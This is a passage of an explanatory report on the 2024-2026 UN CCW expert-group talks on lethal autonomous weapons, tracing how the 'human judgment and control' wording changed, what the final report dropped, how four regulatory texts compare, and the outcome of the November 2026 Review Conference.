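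From 2024 to 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts had to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning it could set out what an agreement might contain without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days and worked from a draft by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the version of 18 December 2025, prohibited the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over their use and effects, and said that states should ensure this through measures such as these:

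- a person in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations
- users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention
- users can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it has a mechanism that destroys or deactivates it
- users confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

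Because of the "and/or", a munition nobody could recall would satisfy the fourth measure if it destroyed itself after an hour. Under the draft, self-destruction was therefore an acceptable substitute for the power to switch a weapon off, although it can only partly replace that power.

### How the phrase changed twice

By May 2025, the chair's draft contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, supporters of the phrase included Australia, Brazil, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the ICRC. Austria and Belgium also supported it but preferred the word "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed even the new phrase, and Russia complained that it was subjective and had no general relation to international law.

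The phrase looks like a compromise. "Appropriate" and "judgment" are close to the wording of the American directive, while "control" is the word campaigners and most governments wanted. "Context" is included because, as Canada explained to the group, people have to judge in the circumstances how much control is necessary and whether to exercise it directly or indirectly. This resembles the "if-then" rules that Amoroso and Tamburrini had proposed.

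Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that in the December version, the chair moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This made it easier to read as a new duty. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds may be acting in good faith, and many delegations thought the proposed wording too weak.

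Before the last session, the chair suggested changing the phrase again, to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement when they design the weapon, set its limits, plan the mission and activate it. The United Kingdom argued that human control is only one of the controls that keep a weapon within the law, and that human judgement is what states must preserve. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise control.

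The group also debated a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore called this impossible for air defences that have only seconds to respond, and thought it contradicted the idea of autonomy. Bangladesh, by contrast, worried that allowing "indirect" control would make the human role remote or procedural.

Dropping "meaningful" probably changed little, because states had never agreed what it required. A government could defend almost any practice under either phrase, although "context-appropriate" makes it easier to argue that jamming or speed justified less control. The second change matters more, because it weakens the interpretation that someone must stay in control during the attack. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Turkey stated that the phrase neither creates a new legal standard nor requires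 constant direct human control. Existing law still requires commanders to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects.

### What the final report lost

The group adopted its report by consensus. The formal date of adoption is 4 September 2026, although the talks ran into the early hours of the next day. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's definition of autonomous weapons, its statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and its restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, and the group removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

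The chair had already cut a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because they saw it as treaty language, and that "should" might weaken duties states already have. Austria, Brazil, Cuba and New Zealand were among those that regretted the cut.

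Another small change affects what the operator must know. Under the December draft, states were to ensure that the responsible people *understood* a weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects. The chair thought this would be difficult to ensure, so under the later text it is enough that these things *can be* understood. A well-documented weapon could meet that requirement even if its operator had never read the documentation.

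France said afterwards that the group still had to work on legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting. Both gaps are serious for software that keeps learning during use.

### The four texts compared

| | American directive | ICRC's proposals | Expert group | Stop Killer Robots' proposals |
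|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What people control** | The use of force, through design, approval and "appropriate" judgement | The weapon's effects in a specific attack | The weapon's use and effects, directly or indirectly | The use of force, with "meaningful" control over every autonomous weapon |
| **What they must know** | How the weapon works, its limits in realistic conditions and its current status | Enough to anticipate, direct and limit its effects in that attack | In December 2025, its capabilities, limits and likely effects; by September 2026, only that people can understand these | The surroundings, how the weapon works and what it might take for a target |
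| **Whether they must be able to intervene** | Not during every attack, but operators need procedures for switching functions off | Yes, in time to matter | In December 2025, either this or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | It strengthens control, alongside other features |

The directive is stricter about intervention in one passage, which incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. These call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Taken literally, this would require an off switch on any weapon that uses AI. But the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon also includes weapons that operators cannot override, so the Pentagon evidently doesn't expect to be able to stop every attack.

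### Which weapons they would allow

The expert group's chair told delegates that the definition in the group's text depends on what a weapon is capable of, whatever its designers intended. The definition covers a weapon if people name only a category of target and the weapon decides which objects to strike, but not if the weapon attacks a specific group of targets that people have identified, such as a particular formation. The American directive draws almost the same line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

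The entries below apply the texts to weapons described earlier. Every use would also have to comply with the law of war.

| | American directive | ICRC's proposals | Expert group | Stop Killer Robots' proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phalanx, supervised by its crew** | Allowed without senior review | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits | Allowed if control is meaningful |
| **Original Harpy** | Allowed after senior review | Restricted: radars are acceptable targets, but nobody can call it off | Allowed where users can anticipate and limit its effects | Restricted or forbidden, depending on what "meaningful" requires |
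| **Munitions that search for tanks for 12 hours within 50 km** | Allowed after senior review | Probably forbidden near civilians | Forbidden where users cannot anticipate the effects | Probably forbidden |
| **Drone that recognises and shoots soldiers** | Allowed after senior review | Forbidden | No specific ban | Forbidden |
| **Drone that follows a vehicle its operator chose** | Allowed without senior review | Not an autonomous weapon | Outside the definition | Probably outside the treaty |

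The texts differ most on the drone that shoots soldiers. Senior American officials could approve it, and the expert group's report would permit any lawful use, but the ICRC and the campaign would ban it even when a careful commander uses it.

The American directive doesn't apply to mines, although the ICRC counts them as autonomous weapons. None of these rules would clearly cover Lavender or Maven, because people approved the strikes. The December draft called on states to reduce automation bias, but only in autonomous weapons. A state could follow all four texts and still let its officers approve targets from an outdated list, as happened before the strike on the school in Minab.

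### Why governments disagree

The United States favours voluntary norms and considers existing law sufficient. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that the Americans sought flexibility on human judgement even in the non-binding text. After the group adopted its report, the American delegation praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement but said states needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons. It proposed expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. If the existing rules need this much explanation, they give commanders less guidance than the American position suggests, though the United States could fairly answer that explaining them does not require a new treaty.

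Russia also argues that existing law fully applies, and it sees no convincing reason for further bans or restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm that war causes. Russia calls human control an important means of complying with the law, but it wants each state to choose the form of control. Under such a rule, a government could promise human control and mean only that a person had set the weapon's parameters. Article 36 made this complaint about the British position in 2013.

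China's position is less clear. In a 2022 working paper it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, act without human control throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover almost no weapon that an army would want. In September 2026 China told the expert group that it still had concerns about specific paragraphs, which it did not name in that statement. It then welcomed the report and said it supported further rules within the CCW if every member could accept the mandate.

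Some governments would rather keep talking. India wants time for structured discussion and warns against stigmatising new technology or ignoring states' different security situations. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, does not want the group's work to become a basis for a binding treaty.

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Panama and many other states want a binding treaty. Austria fears that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" will undermine the law, and argues that another round of discussion without a clear aim would solve nothing. Panama says states need a rule on human control to determine who is responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon breaks the law. Switzerland wants a binding treaty but would accept one that also contained political commitments.

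In September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were CCW members, about 55% of the 128. By the middle of the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states, but JURIST describes these as supporting *or open to* negotiating a binding instrument, so the two totals may not be comparable.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

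The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed one. The members approved a final document that gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an international instrument. The group will then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

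The previous mandate was only for elements of an instrument, so the members have taken a modest step forward. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called it significant. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, while Stop Killer Robots called the decision diluted and said it would delay bans on weapons that target people.

Under the new mandate, any member can still block a binding protocol when the drafting ends, which remains the main obstacle. Panama had suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol, but adopting the protocol would probably still require consensus. Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either ban. South Africa, which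 wants a treaty, warned against negotiating outside the CCW because it could divide the members further.
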